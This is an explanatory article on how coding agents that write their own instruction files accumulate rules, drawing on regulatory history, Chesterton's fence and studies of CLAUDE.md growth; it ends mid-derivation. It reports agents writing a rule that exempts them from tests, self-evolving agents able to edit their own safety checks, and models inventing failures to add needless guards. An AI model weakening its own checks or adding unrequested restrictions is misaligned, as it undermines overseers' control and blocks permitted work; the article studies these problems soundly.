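# Preventing uncontrolled accumulation of instructions in agents that write their own rules

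## Agents that write their own instructions

A coding agent is a program built around a large language model that works on software with some independence, opening and changing files, running commands and reacting to the results. Many coding agents keep text files of guidance about the project they work on. People write some of this guidance, but agents increasingly add to it themselves. After a failure or a correction, an agent adds a line that it reads again in later sessions. An agent's *instruction set* is all the standing text it reads as guidance on how to act, and a *rule* is one standing instruction in that set. The *maintainer* is whoever edits the set, and the *executor* is the agent that works under it. The same model may fill both roles.

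Instruction sets tend to grow. This is a problem only when the number of standing rules grows more than the work requires, which we call *accumulation*. Legislatures and regulators have long had a similar problem, and their attempts to deal with it suggest remedies for agents.

### What the model can see

A language model keeps no memory from one session to the next. Apart from what it learned in training, it can use only its *context window*, the text it takes in each time it produces a reply. In Claude Code, the AI company Anthropic's coding agent, the window holds the user's instructions, the files the agent has read, its own replies, and some material that never appears on the screen. Developers measure the window in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and several current Claude models accept a million tokens.

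Each new session starts with a fresh context window, so a lesson carries over only if somebody writes it to a file and the software loads that file next time.

### One turn of the cycle

Imagine an online bookshop whose software a coding agent looks after. The shop's programmers start the agent off with an instruction file of five rules. Some months later the agent, busy with another repair, upgrades the library that handles dates. The tests pass. The next morning some customers see delivery dates that are a day early. A programmer reverses the upgrade and tells the agent what happened, and the agent adds a line to the file: "Do not upgrade the date library." In the next session the agent reads that line and leaves the library alone, though nothing in its window mentions delivery dates. After a year the file holds sixty rules, including these:

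| Rule | Text in the file | What led to it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Run the full test suite before every commit. | The programmers wrote it at the start. |
| 23 | Do not upgrade the date library. | Customers saw wrong delivery dates. |
| 48 | If a change affects only wording, commit it without running the tests. | A programmer waited twenty minutes for a spelling correction. |

(To commit a change is to save it in the project's history.) The file contains only the middle column.

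The invented bookshop follows the same cycle as the framework in *Self-Improving AI Coding Agents Through Accumulated Behavioral Rules* (2026). In that framework, the agent writes code and goes through its own checklist before a human reviewer comments. When the team accepts a comment that points to a general kind of mistake rather than a typing slip, a new rule goes into the instruction file, which every later session loads. The paper calls this a "ratchet effect" because the range of errors the agent can detect by itself only grows. One of its rules, R17, tells the agent to add new internal network clients to a security allowlist. Unlike Rule 23 in the bookshop, which has no *recorded reason*, R17 comes with the date it was added, its purpose, and the review comment that prompted it. These details cover most of what a recorded reason should include, which is a note, kept with the rule,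 of which failure the rule addresses and how it has worked since.

Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Coding Agents*, a survey of 108 methods, describe the cycle more generally. Experience from a task leads to a proposed change in the agent, and the change takes effect only if someone or something accepts it. A proposal may add, revise or delete. The bookshop's agent only ever adds. If $R_t$ is its set of rules after $t$ rounds and $r$ is the proposed rule, then

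$$R_{t+1} = \begin{cases} R_t \cup \{r\} & \text{if the proposal is accepted} \\ R_t & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

and the number of rules can never fall, however strict the acceptance step is.

Zhou and colleagues also warn that a successful repair does not validate the general lesson an agent draws from it. In the bookshop, reversing the upgrade fixed the delivery dates, which is good evidence that one version of the library was wrong for this shop but poor evidence for the permanent ban on upgrades in rule 23.

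### The kinds of instruction text

Most instruction sets are made up of four kinds of text, which differ in who usually writes them and when they enter the context window. The table describes them for Claude Code.

| Kind | Usual writer | Loads at session start | Loads later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction file for the whole project | A person, or the agent on request | The whole file | |
| Path-scoped rule | A person | Nothing | The rule, when the agent opens a matching file |
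| Skill | A person or the agent | A short description | The full procedure, when someone invokes it |
| Auto memory | The agent | The start of an index | Detailed notes, when the agent opens them |

**Instruction files** are plain text. Claude Code's is called CLAUDE.md. More than 60,000 open-source projects use AGENTS.md, an open format for the same purpose. Its designers describe it as a README for agents, after the file that traditionally introduces a project to human readers. Typical entries are commands for installing and testing the software, or conventions such as single quotes and no semicolons. Anthropic advises users to add a line when Claude makes the same mistake a second time, or when they type a correction they also typed last session. The bookshop's agent wrote rule 23 after a single failure, which is too early by that standard.

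A large project may have many such files, one for each part. Claude Code joins those in the working directory and the directories above it into one text, and loads files in subdirectories only when it works there. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, also joins files from the top of the project down. According to OpenAI's *Custom instructions with AGENTS.md*, Codex does this once per run, before starting work, and stops adding files when their combined size reaches 32 KiB, unless the user raises the limit. Anthropic recommends keeping each CLAUDE.md under 200 lines, but Claude Code loads a file of up to 4 MiB in full at launch, which is far more text than anyone would write by hand.

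**Path-scoped rules** apply to part of a project. In Claude Code, "rule" can mean either a single instruction or a whole file in a dedicated folder. Such a file can begin with a list of path patterns, in which case it loads automatically when the agent reads or edits a matching file. The bookshop could attach rule 23 to the file that lists its software libraries, so that the rule loads only in sessions where the agent reads or edits that list.

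**Skills** are stored procedures, such as the steps for releasing a new version of the shop. At startup the agent sees only each skill's name and description, which take about 100 tokens by Anthropic's estimate, so sixty skills would take about 6,000. The full text enters the context window when the user invokes the skill or the agent judges it relevant, and it stays there for the rest of the session. Loading skills on demand saves space, but the agent can miss useful advice if the user doesn't invoke the skill and the agent doesn't decide to open it.

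The kinds also differ in how they survive a long session. When the window is nearly full, Claude Code *compacts* the conversation, replacing it with a summary, and then rereads the project's main CLAUDE.md from disk. It reloads a path-scoped rule only when the agent next works on a matching file. It restores the first 5,000 tokens of each skill, starting with the most recently invoked, up to a total of 25,000 tokens, so skills from early in the session may drop out altogether. An agent can therefore lose a rule partway through a session even though nobody has edited the instruction set.

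### Notes the agent writes for itself

Claude Code's *auto memory* is the clearest case of an agent writing its own instructions. It is on by default in local sessions. As the agent works, it decides what would be useful in a future conversation and saves four kinds of notes: facts about the user, feedback (corrections, and approaches the user has confirmed), the state of the project, and pointers to outside information. The agent also saves requests such as "always use pnpm, not npm" to auto memory, unless the user asks it to put them in CLAUDE.md.

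In Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026), Thariq Shihipar writes that the company used to encourage people to save lines to CLAUDE.md with a keyboard shortcut, but Claude now saves relevant memories automatically. Anthropic has also narrowed what Claude should save. An earlier version of its documentation, *How Claude remembers your project*, listed debugging insights and architecture notes among the contents of auto memory. According to the current version, Claude skips anything it can work out from the software itself, including architecture and debugging fixes, and anything CLAUDE.md already covers.

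Claude Code stores the agent's notes in a separate folder for each project, with one file per memory and an index called MEMORY.md. Each session loads the first 200 lines or 25 KB of the index, whichever limit comes first. When the agent writes to the index, Claude Code checks its size. If the index is close to a limit, Claude Code sends the agent a reminder to shorten entries and to merge or drop stale ones. If the index is over a limit, Claude Code sends an error message with an instruction to rewrite it, because the next session will not load the excess. These limits apply only to the index, and the individual notes do not expire. Claude Code deletes old session transcripts after a set period but leaves memory files in place until the user or the agent edits or deletes them.

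Zhou and colleagues list fourteen products that make lasting changes to the agent, thirteen of which store those changes in memory, skills or similar resources. None is publicly documented as retraining its model on what happened in a user's project. Some products require a person to review what the agent writes before the agent uses it. Google's Gemini CLI, for example, holds its proposed notes and skills until the user approves them, while Claude Code writes its notes directly and lets the user inspect them afterwards.

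### Guidance and enforcement

These written instructions do not guarantee how the agent will behave. Anthropic describes both CLAUDE.md and auto memory as "context, not enforced configuration". Claude Code passes the contents of CLAUDE.md to the model as a message, and the model tries to follow them but may not do so exactly. It is more likely to fail when the instructions are vague or conflict with each other.

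Claude Code offers *hooks* for anything that must happen every time. These are small programs that run at fixed points, such as before the agent uses a tool. A hook could reject any command that upgrades the bookshop's date library, even if the model issues it. Duke University's *Introduction and Control Model*, a guide to Codex, similarly assigns enforceable boundaries to configuration files, and behaviour and style to AGENTS.md and skills. A maintainer can also combine written rules with enforcement. *TellOnce* (2026) describes a system that turns a user's correction into a written rule and, where possible, a check that runs during later tasks and can block an action or ask for a revision. Such checks suit some rules better than others, because a program can easily detect a change in a library's version but has more difficulty deciding whether a change "affects only wording", as rule 48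 requires.

### The vocabulary of law

Legal rules also work through people who must read, interpret and follow them, and several legal terms are useful here. A *statute* is a law that a legislature passes. A *regulation* is a binding rule that a government agency issues under powers granted by a statute. A *code*, in the legal sense, arranges laws by subject so that readers need not search year by year. *Regulatory accumulation* is the build-up of regulations as agencies issue new ones and leave most of the old ones in force. The term includes both needed and unneeded regulations, so it is broader than accumulation as defined above. A *sunset provision* is a clause that ends a law or rule on a set date unless someone renews it. *Consolidation* restates many rules as fewer without changing what they require.

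### Why compare the two

The case for learning from law rests on three premises, each of which has to hold for agents as well as for governments:

1. Maintainers add rules in response to incidents.
2. Adding a rule is easier than removing one.
3. Those who must follow the rules have limited attention.

If the first two hold, a set of rules will grow larger than its purpose requires, even if every addition was sensible at the time. The third makes the extra length harmful rather than just untidy.

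For agents, the first premise is often an explicit policy. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (2026), a case study of one software repository, quotes a standing order that any agent mistake likely to recur must lead to a written rule or an automatic check. Cat Wu of Anthropic's Claude Code team told Simon Willison in *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (2026) that after an incident, the team asks how to update its automated code review to catch the fault next time. The case study also supports the second premise, since the repository had no automatic way to retire old lessons and its owner had pruned the rules only once, by hand. Because the study covers one person's project, it shows that the pattern occurs but not how common it is.

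The third premise needs more care. Sixty short rules fit easily into a window of a million tokens, but the model may not follow them all reliably. Anthropic tells users that longer files reduce adherence, though this is vendor advice rather than experimental evidence. Shihipar reports that transcripts of Anthropic's own use contained conflicting instructions within a single request, such as "leave documentation as appropriate" and "DO NOT add comments". Claude could usually work out what the user wanted, but it had to think harder first.

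Even if all three premises hold, remedies drawn from the comparison may not work, because agents differ from governments in two important ways.

An agent can write the rules it must follow. Legislators must also obey the laws they pass, but courts interpret those laws and voters can remove the legislators. The bookshop's agent wrote rule 48, which spares it work, based on its own reading of one complaint. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) discusses an extreme form of this, in which an agent can redesign its own structure, including its safety checks. That discussion concerns executable components, but a note that reads "ask before editing this file" has a similar weakness if the agent can edit the file.

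The other difference favours agents, because their tasks can be run again. A government cannot repeat last year with one statute missing, but the bookshop's programmers can restore an old copy of the software, give the agent the same job with and without rule 23, and compare the results. Zhou and colleagues explain that software suits this well because a saved version of the project, its environment and its tests together define an experiment that others can replay. They add that unreliable tests, outside services and the model's randomness can still change the outcome, so a single pair of runs is weak evidence. A rerun also tests only what the chosen tasks exercise. The bookshop's tests passed on the day the delivery dates went wrong, and they would pass again with rule 23 removed unless somebody has since added a test for those dates.

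## Why rules keep being added

An instruction set can grow for good reasons. If the bookshop starts shipping to Canada, its agent has new taxes and address formats to handle, and three new rules about them may be exactly what the work needs. To tell that kind of growth from accumulation, compare the file with its *minimum cover*, the smallest set of instructions that achieves the best attainable compliance with what the work requires. Let $n_t$ be the number of standing rules at time $t$ and $m_t$ the number in the minimum cover. The surplus, $b_t = n_t - m_t$, is the file's *bloat*. Accumulation between an earlier time $s$ and a later time $t$ is the growth in rules minus the growth in requirements:

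$$A = (n_t - n_s) - (m_t - m_s) = b_t - b_s$$

Suppose the bookshop needed all five of its original rules and the work now needs 25. The file has gained 55 rules, of which 20 are justified, so accumulation is 35. Accumulation can also happen when nobody adds a rule. If the shop stops shipping to Canada but keeps its three rules about those shipments, $m$ falls by three, $n$ doesn't change, and accumulation is three.

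Nobody can read $m$ off the file, so a maintainer has to judge rules one by one. *The Consequences of Regulatory Accumulation and a Proposed Solution* (McLaughlin and Williams, 2014) offers a rough test for regulations. A rule is functional if it addresses a current and significant risk, reduces that risk, and does so without serious side effects or excessive cost. A rule may fail the test because the danger has passed or never existed. It also fails if the risk has already fallen to a safe level, but this is harder to apply because the rule may be what keeps the risk low. For example, the bookshop's delivery dates have been correct since rule 23 banned upgrades of the date library, but they would also be correct if the ban were useless.

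### Rules made after events

*Regulatory Improvement Commission* (Mandel and Carew, 2013), a memo for the Progressive Policy Institute, a US think tank, traces the growth of regulation to how governments react to events. An accounting scandal, a batch of tainted food or a new technology creates pressure to act, and governments respond by adding rules to those already in force. The memo's best-known examples are the Sarbanes-Oxley and Dodd-Frank Acts, which added financial rules after shocks to the financial system.

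A 1993 executive order tells US agencies to adopt a regulation only if its benefits justify its costs, but agencies make that comparison one rule at a time. Mandel and Carew argue that the costs of several rules do not simply add up, because rules can interact. In their example, two regulations cost \$10 million each and their interaction adds another \$10 million, so the total is \$30 million, but the standard method gives \$20 million. Each regulation could therefore pass its own test even if the two together cost more than they are worth.

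They describe three ways in which this happens. The first is the number of rules, which they compare to pebbles in a stream because a few make no difference but enough of them block the flow. The second is interaction between particular rules. Safety standards favour heavier cars and fuel standards favour lighter ones, so a manufacturer pays extra to satisfy both. Adding rules creates more pairs that might interact, from 10 pairs among the bookshop's first five rules to 1,770 among sixty. The third is what they call behavioural overload, in which managers give so much attention to compliance that they neglect the business, or concentrate on the rules that inspectors are likely to enforce.

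Mandel and Carew argue that old rules survive because the agencies that wrote them also review them. Every president since Jimmy Carter has ordered such reviews, with limited results. Agencies short of staff and data give priority to new rules, and repealing an old one may require an agency to admit that it never worked.

The memo argues that Congress should create a commission, and its cases illustrate the mechanism but don't measure it. Still, much of the account applies to agents. A coding agent has no reputation or budget to protect, but it too starts each session with a task that somebody wants done now. Deleting a rule should be easier for an agent than for an agency, which must repeal a regulation through the same procedure it used to issue it. But nothing prompts the agent to delete rules, because failures draw attention to missing rules and an obsolete rule seldom causes a failure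 that anyone notices.

### What counts of regulation measure

The usual evidence that regulations accumulate is the length of the Code of Federal Regulations, which collects the general and permanent rules of US federal agencies. Mandel and Carew give 71,224 pages for 1975 and 169,301 for 2011. *Ten Thousand Commandments 2026* (Crews, 2026) reports 190,627 pages at the end of 2023, the latest figure the National Archives had logged. Its publisher, the Competitive Enterprise Institute, campaigns against regulation, but the page counts are official.

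A finer measure counts words that impose a duty or a ban, such as "shall", "must" and "prohibited". McLaughlin and Williams found about 835,000 of these restrictions in 1997 and more than a million by 2010. In the newest count, Patrick McLaughlin and Dariel Rozinsky found that the code lost 6,338 restrictions during the first year of the second Trump administration (abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *McLaughlin & Rozinsky on When Regulatory Metrics Disagree*, 2026). That is a fall of 0.56 percent, which implies a starting total of about 1.13 million. The annual series has declined in only six of 55 year-to-year changes.

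Other measures give a very different picture of roughly the same period. The White House office that reviews regulations reported 646 deregulatory actions and five significant regulatory ones. McLaughlin and Rozinsky used a language model to classify 2,334 final rules by their text, and verified the model's quotations. They found that 481 rules reduced burdens and 671 increased them. The two tallies cover different units and dates, so neither refutes the other, but quoting only one would be misleading.

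Some of the disagreement comes from different ideas of what counts as a rule. *Can Trump's Regulatory Reforms Be Measured?* (McLaughlin, 2026) mentions a part of the code that contained only a cross-reference to other rules. Removing it shortened the text but reduced the burden on almost nobody. Documents also vary in how many obligations they impose. *Recent Rulemakings Reviewed* (Leahey, 2026) counted 234 final rules in October 2026 that together imposed 1,365 obligations, an average of about six each, though one Coast Guard rule imposed only one.

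None of these figures measures accumulation as defined above, because none includes $m$. Some of the added pages address needs that didn't exist in 1975, such as regulating mobile health apps. A count of lines in an agent's instruction file also omits $m$. The federal figures do show that additions have outweighed removals in most years, and that net growth slowed from about 2,700 pages a year between 1975 and 2011 to about 1,800 a year between 2011 and 2023.

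### Do rules breed rules?

*Limits to bureaucratic growth* (Schulz, 1998) examined the records of a large US research university and found that it produced new rules more slowly as the number of existing rules rose. The study used a method from population ecology for studying how a population's birth rate depends on its size. One would expect the opposite result if rules bred rules. Each new rule might require exceptions, definitions and further rules to close its loopholes, and a large rule book would then grow faster than a small one.

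Schulz attributes the result to organisational learning. An organisation with many rules handles more of its problems by routine, so it meets fewer situations that seem new and has fewer occasions to write a rule. Something similar could happen in the bookshop. Once rule 23 stops the agent from upgrading the date library, upgrades cause no more incidents and prompt no more rules. The agent also never finds out that a later version works, so rule-writing may slow partly because the agent has less information.

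Slower births do not by themselves stop the total from rising. Suppose, purely for illustration, that new rules arrive at a rate inversely proportional to the number in force, and that nobody deletes any:

$$\frac{dn}{dt} = \frac{a}{n} \quad\Rightarrow\quad n_t = \sqrt{n_0^2 + 2at}$$

If the bookshop goes from five rules to sixty in its first year, it has about 120 after four years. Growth slows sharply but never ends. The total levels off only if the bookshop stops adding rules or removes them as fast as it adds them, so a study of rule births alone cannot show whether it will. *The Dynamics of Rules* (March, Schulz and Zhou, 2000) covers revisions and suspensions as well as births.

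"Rules breed rules" can also mean that external rules lead an organisation to write more internal ones, and Schulz's finding does not apply to that meaning. *Do Rules Breed Rules?* (2016) examines how this happened at Gasunie, a Dutch gas company, with red tape as a by-product. In the terms used here, an external rule that an organisation must obey raises $m$, so the internal rules it needs in response are justified growth, and only the rules beyond those count as accumulation.

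A body of rules can also grow through changes to existing rules. *Weber and legal rule evolution*, a study of one regional water law over 90 years, found that most expansion came from revisions to existing sections. Court interpretations, changes of governing party and shocks such as war drove this expansion. The law still became shorter over the period, because phases of gradual growth alternated with rapid collapses. For agents, this means that the rules can get longer even when their number is stable, and that a set of rules that usually grows may still shrink overall if somebody occasionally makes large cuts.

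The federal data fit Schulz's pattern only loosely. According to the George Washington University Regulatory Studies Center's *Reviewing the Second Trump Administration’s First Year with RegStats* (2026), agencies issued about 4,500 final rules a year in the late 1990s and about 2,300 in 2025. But individual rules seem to have become longer, and agencies usually slow down in a new president's first year, so density is at most one of several explanations for the decline.

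### The habit of adding

Even a maintainer with time to spare and no reason to defend old rules might not think of removing one. *More is More* (Santagata and De Nobili, 2024) summarises experiments on this that Gabrielle Adams and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2021. People had to stabilise a Lego structure, improve a miniature golf course, make a grid symmetrical or rewrite a summary. They tended to add elements, often even when removing some would have been simpler and taken fewer steps. Asking people to "improve" a design strengthened the tendency more than asking them to make it worse. Another team later replicated three of the eight experiments.

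Santagata and De Nobili gave similar puzzles to language models. In one, the model had to turn "abb" into a palindrome by adding or removing a single letter, which gives "abba" or "bb". Claude 3.5 Sonnet added a letter every time, and GPT-3.5 Turbo did so in 99.5 percent of its valid answers. The order of the words "add" and "remove" cannot explain this, since half the prompts reversed it. In another puzzle, the model had to make a five-brick Lego tower and a four-brick one the same height. Claude 3.5 Sonnet always added a brick and GPT-3.5 Turbo did so in 76 percent of its valid answers, but Llama 3.1 70B removed one in 98 percent.

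That exception means the direction of the bias depends on the model and the task. The experiment has other weaknesses as evidence about agents. In both puzzles, adding and removing worked equally well, so a model that preferred one was not passing over a better answer. Repeating one question a thousand times also doesn't show how models would answer other questions. The prompt told the model to imagine being a regular person in a scientific study, which may have led it to imitate human habits. The task closest to maintaining an instruction file was separate from the puzzles. In it, a small model, Mistral 7B, revised summaries and made them longer in 59 to 75 percent of cases. All these models date from 2024 or earlier, and current ones may behave differently.

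### A guard against something that never happens

*Phantom Guardrails* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models on a task much closer to rule maintenance, with a known right answer. The paper studies the *harness* (the prompts, filters and checks around an agent). In the experiment, a model acting as the maintainer read records of an agent's games and decided which *guards* (small checks that run during play) to put around the agent.

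The game takes place on a four-by-four board. Each record lists four moves and labels each one as legal or illegal. The maintainer can choose any of four guards: one repairs malformed moves, one adds notes to the agent's view of the board, one blocks moves off the board, and one blocks a "special-rule violation". The last guard is a trap because it acts only on illegal castling, a move borrowed from chess that the program generating the games cannot produce. Violations exist only where the researchers insert them by hand, and a simple deterministic program can check every game for them.

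Five models each made twelve attempts on every set of games, or *pool*. There were three main pools:

- In one, the researchers had inserted four illegal castling moves. The models turned the guard on in all 60 runs, so they could recognise a real need for it.
- Another held only legal moves with no visible pattern. The models never turned the guard on, and in 54 of 60 runs they chose no guards at all.
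- The third also held only legal moves, but in a few of its twelve games the agent played the same square more than once. That broke no rule. In 15 of 60 runs the maintainer turned the castling guard on anyway, typically explaining that the agent had illegally returned to an occupied square.

The model had apparently filled a gap in the evidence with a familiar rule from other board games. Further runs, all on legal games, showed that three conditions had to hold at the same time when the model made a single proposal.

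| Change to the set-up | Runs with the needless guard |
|---|---|
| None (repeated squares, as above) | 15 of 60 |
| Repeated square planted in exactly four of twelve games | 13 of 60 |
| Pattern that resembles no familiar game rule | 0 of 180 |
| Added note that the legality labels cover every rule | 0 of 60 |
| Neutral instruction, with no mention of failures | 0 of 60 |

The model added a needless guard only when the pattern looked like a breach of a known rule, the list of rules seemed open-ended, and the instruction implied that there were failures. The original prompt told the model that it was looking at "failing games". When the prompt instead referred to "logged games" and asked for whatever guards the evidence warranted, the model added the needless guard in 0 of 60 trials, which is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 6 percent.

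How often a maintainer invents a failure seems to depend heavily on which model does the maintaining. Across the first five models, the overall rate was 25 percent, or 15 cases, but 11 of those came from the 12 runs of glm-5.1. Another model invented a failure three times, a third once, and two never. Of three models that the researchers added later, one did so twice in twelve runs and the others not at all. Eight models are too few to give a reliable average.

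### When the loop only adds

Instruction files grow through repeated additions, which a test of a single proposal doesn't capture. Wang and colleagues therefore also ran a four-round loop in which the maintainer, like the bookshop's agent, could add guards but never remove them. The prompt no longer implied that there had been failures, and even stated that all twelve games were free of them. The loop accepted any addition that did not lower the number of failure-free games, so the castling guard, which changed nothing, always qualified. The guard was present in one of the 60 trials after the first round and in 11 after the fourth.

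If the guard enters with probability $q$ in each round and never leaves, the chance that it is present after $k$ rounds is

$$1-(1-q)^k$$

The measured $q$ was 0.05, so the formula gives 19 percent after four rounds, close to the observed 11 in 60 (18 percent). It would give 64 percent after twenty rounds, but that extrapolation assumes every model is equally prone to adding the guard, and two of the five models never added it in the loop.

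The loop also changed which models went wrong. glm-5.1 dropped to 5 cases in 12, while deepseek-v4-flash, which had never chosen the guard in a single proposal, also reached 5. The best available explanation is that being asked every round what to add sometimes leads a model to find something, even when its score is already perfect. This fits a related test in which models reviewed guards already in place and removed the useless one 88 percent of the time, so they could remove rules when the set-up allowed it.

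A stricter loop accepted a proposal only if it raised the score. On games with some real failures, it still accepted the castling guard twice in 60 trials, bundled with guards that fixed real problems. The researchers then required the maintainer to cite, for each guard, a game containing a failure that the guard would remove, and had the checking program confirm it. With this requirement, the loop never accepted the castling guard, which was guaranteed because there was no castling failure to cite. The more informative result is that it still accepted the useful guards every time.

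### What carries over to deployed agents

The experiment shows that some models can invent a failure from harmless evidence, and that an acceptance test will let the resulting rule through if it checks only whether things got worse. Because the experiment used a toy game, it cannot show how often real agents write rules against imaginary failures. The game has one set of familiar rules to import and four ready-made guards to choose from. A needless guard does no harm during play, whereas a needless line in an instruction file takes up space and may change what the agent does. The add-only loop was also a deliberate simplification.

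These conditions are common in practice. Prompting an agent at the end of every session for a lesson to record presupposes that there was one. Software has many well-known rules that a harmless pattern might resemble. Maintainers can't use the note that worked in the game, because they could not honestly promise that the list of ways a bookshop's software can fail is complete. They can use a neutral prompt, though it was not enough in the loop.

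Asking for a confirmed failure is the most promising of the remedies, but confirmation is much harder outside the game. Wang and colleagues had this difficulty in a variant about security. Models seemed to build unnecessary defences in 59 of 60 runs, until a review found that some of the supposedly harmless text contained real attacks. With better controls, the effect of security-related words was indistinguishable from chance. In a software project, the closest equivalent to the checking program is a test that fails without the new rule and passes with it, but many rules about style or judgement have no such test.

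The bookshop's rule 23 would also have met the requirement, even though it is too broad, because the failure behind it was real. Confirming a failure doesn't determine how long the resulting rule should last, either.

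## Forgotten reasons and undeleted rules

Until 1827, anyone who took a Master of Arts degree at Oxford first had to swear never to agree to the reconciliation of Henry Symeonis. Nothing in the university's statutes indicated who he was. According to Bodleian Libraries' *The persistence of tradition* (2023), he was a rich townsman whom Henry III fined in 1242, along with several others, for murdering a student. In 1264 the king pardoned him and ordered the university to let him live in Oxford in peace. The university seems to have refused, and it wrote its hostility into the statutes.

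The university kept the oath long after people had forgotten the murder behind it. In 1608 Brian Twyne, the university's first Keeper of the Archives, wrote that Symeonis had falsely claimed a degree to get into a foreign monastery, but gave no source. A proposal to drop the oath failed in January 1652, and the university finally abolished it in 1827. Nobody recorded the reasons for either decision. An archivist, Reginald Lane Poole, worked out who Symeonis had been 85 years after the oath was abolished.

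A rule can lose its original intent in two ways. People can forget the reason while the text survives, as happened with the Oxford oath. They can also reword the text until it no longer serves its purpose, which is a risk when someone condenses many rules into fewer. The bookshop's rule 23, which bans upgrading the date library, resembles the Oxford oath because it has no recorded reason.

### Chesterton's fence

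The best-known argument for leaving such rules alone comes from the English writer G. K. Chesterton. The Society of G.K. Chesterton's *Taking a Fence Down* traces it to his 1929 book *The Thing*. A reformer comes across a fence on a road, sees no use for it and wants to clear it away. A wiser reformer refuses to allow this until the first can explain what the fence is for. Spelled out, the argument runs:

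1. Fences do not grow by themselves, so somebody had a reason for putting this one up.
2. Until we know that reason, we cannot judge whether it was a good one or whether it still applies.
3. We should not remove what we cannot judge.
4. So we should not remove the fence until we know the reason for it.

The first premise looks weaker now that machines write much of the code. *Chesterton's Fence is no more* (2025), a programmer's essay, describes code that tried a database request up to five times, waiting longer after each failure. The programmer would once have assumed that someone added the retries after an outage, but a language model had written the code and over-engineered a simple request. The essay proposes treating any behaviour without a test as unnecessary. That policy would have failed the bookshop, which had no test for delivery dates when it needed one. *The problem with Chesterton's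 Fence* objects more generally that the effort somebody spent on a thing is poor evidence that the thing is useful.

The third premise causes a problem when nobody can learn why a rule was made. *Never tear down a fence until you know why it was erected* gives the hypothetical example of an old woman who liked pink, painted a road pink without permission and died without telling anyone why. By Chesterton's argument, the road must stay pink forever. The premise also assumes that keeping a fence has no drawback and that removing it can't be undone. Neither is true of an agent's rules, because every rule takes up some of the model's attention, and a programmer can restore a deleted line from the project's history.

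Even a rule that had a good reason may have outlived it. Burget (2022), in *Chesterton's Fence vs The Onion in the Varnish*, retells a story from the chemist Primo Levi, who worked in a factory where the varnish recipe included a raw onion. Levi found that workers had once used the onion to test the temperature, since it fried when the varnish was hot enough. Burget saw a conflict between this story and Chesterton's fence, but one reader replied that whether to investigate something and whether to remove it are separate questions. Similarly, Wikipedia's page on Chesterton's fence advises editors to research a policy's history before proposing to change it and, if the original problem has gone, to say so in their argument.

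That advice assumes that the editor can find out the reason. *Chesterton's Thicket, an LLM code anti pattern* argues that coding agents can't, but follow Chesterton's principle anyway. They treat whatever code they find as deliberate, though they rarely know why it is there because they have no memory of earlier sessions. Each session preserves the restrictions left by the one before, most of which never mattered.

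### What happens to rules in real projects

In *Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?*, Chakrabarti (2026) argues that instruction files grow because adding a rule is always easy, but deleting one safely requires knowing why it is there, and that knowledge is gradually lost. Chakrabarti calls the result "catastrophic remembering", after *catastrophic forgetting*, in which a neural network loses old skills as it learns new ones.

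To test the idea, Chakrabarti collected every version of the instruction files in 1,867 public software projects. A program split the files into single instructions and tracked each one across versions, producing 247,694 instruction lifetimes. The number of instructions in the average file grew by 226 percent at its peak, while the instructions became only slightly longer. A minority of files accounts for much of that average growth. The median file with more than one version ended only about 19 percent larger than it began, and about a quarter of the projects lost instructions overall.

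Chakrabarti found that 67.2 percent of the instructions that disappeared were removed in a *wholesale rewrite*, an edit that removes most of a file at once without a separate judgment on each rule. Any commit that removed at least 75 percent of a file's instructions counted as one. Nearly a third of these commits left the file empty. Complaints about the file's length appeared in 5 percent of the commit titles, and complaints that the file had stopped working appeared in none.

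Files began to grow again right after a rewrite. In 52 files with enough history on both sides of the first rewrite, the median count grew by 2.8 percent per commit before it and 4.8 percent after it, but the second rate applies to a much smaller file. Measured against its size just before the rewrite, the median file gained about 21 percentage points in the ten commits before and 12 in the ten after. The faster percentage growth also disappears under one of the three definitions of a rewrite that Chakrabarti tried.

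In these projects, a file twice as long received about 10 percent more additions, whereas the university that Schulz studied wrote new rules more slowly as its rule book grew.

### Older rules are safer from deletion

The *deletion hazard* is the chance that a rule which has survived so far will be deleted at the next edit. Chakrabarti measured it from the 40,355 instructions that maintainers removed outside wholesale rewrites, and found that it falls as rules age. This fits the theory that the reasons for rules are forgotten over time, so Chakrabarti compared that theory with four rival explanations.

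| Rival explanation | What it predicts | What Chakrabarti found |
|---|---|---|
| Rules go out of date | The hazard rises with age | It falls |
| The project moves on to other concerns | The hazard rises with age | It falls |
| Fragile rules die early and leave sturdy ones | The hazard falls along a particular curve | The curve fits worse than a constant hazard |
| Maintainers spread a fixed effort over longer files | The number of deletions stays level as files grow | Deletions increase, and the hazard falls with age even after controlling for file size |

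Another finding supports the theory more directly. People deleted their own instructions 1.33 times as often as other people deleted them, as one would expect if authors remember their reasons for longer.

But the table leaves out a simple explanation that involves no forgetting, which is that maintainers delete mistaken rules and keep sound ones. Suppose a quarter of new rules are mistakes, and at each edit maintainers delete a fifth of the remaining mistakes and none of the sound rules. The hazard of deletion then falls with age along nearly the same curve that Chakrabarti found, because the mistakes run out, and three quarters of the rules stay for good. Chakrabarti's test of the fragile-rules explanation does not exclude this one, because the test assumes that fragility varies smoothly from rule to rule. Authors would also delete more of their own rules if they were correcting recent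 errors. The field data are therefore compatible with forgetting but do not establish it as the cause.

### Why growth can continue for ever

In Chakrabarti's model, a maintainer deletes a rule only if its reason is still recoverable and the rule turns out to be surplus. If $\rho(a)$ and $s(a)$ are the chances of these two things when the rule is $a$ edits old, the deletion hazard is

$$h(a) = \rho(a)\,s(a)$$

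Chakrabarti assumes that $\rho$ shrinks by the same proportion at every edit. With a constant $s$, the best fit to the data is

$$h(a) = 0.072\,e^{-0.222a}$$

so the hazard halves about every three edits. A rule has a 5.8 percent chance of deletion at its first edit, 2.4 percent at its fifth and 0.8 percent at its tenth. To find the share of rules that nobody ever deletes, multiply the chances of surviving each edit:

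$$S_\infty = \prod_{a=1}^{\infty}\bigl(1-h(a)\bigr) \approx 0.745$$

The product stays above zero because the hazards add up to a finite total, about 0.29. After about a dozen edits, a rule faces almost no further risk of deletion, and 74.5 percent of rules are never deleted.

Now suppose that maintainers add ten rules at every edit. About 7.45 of each batch will never go, so the file grows along a straight line:

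$$n_t \approx 7.45\,t + 12$$

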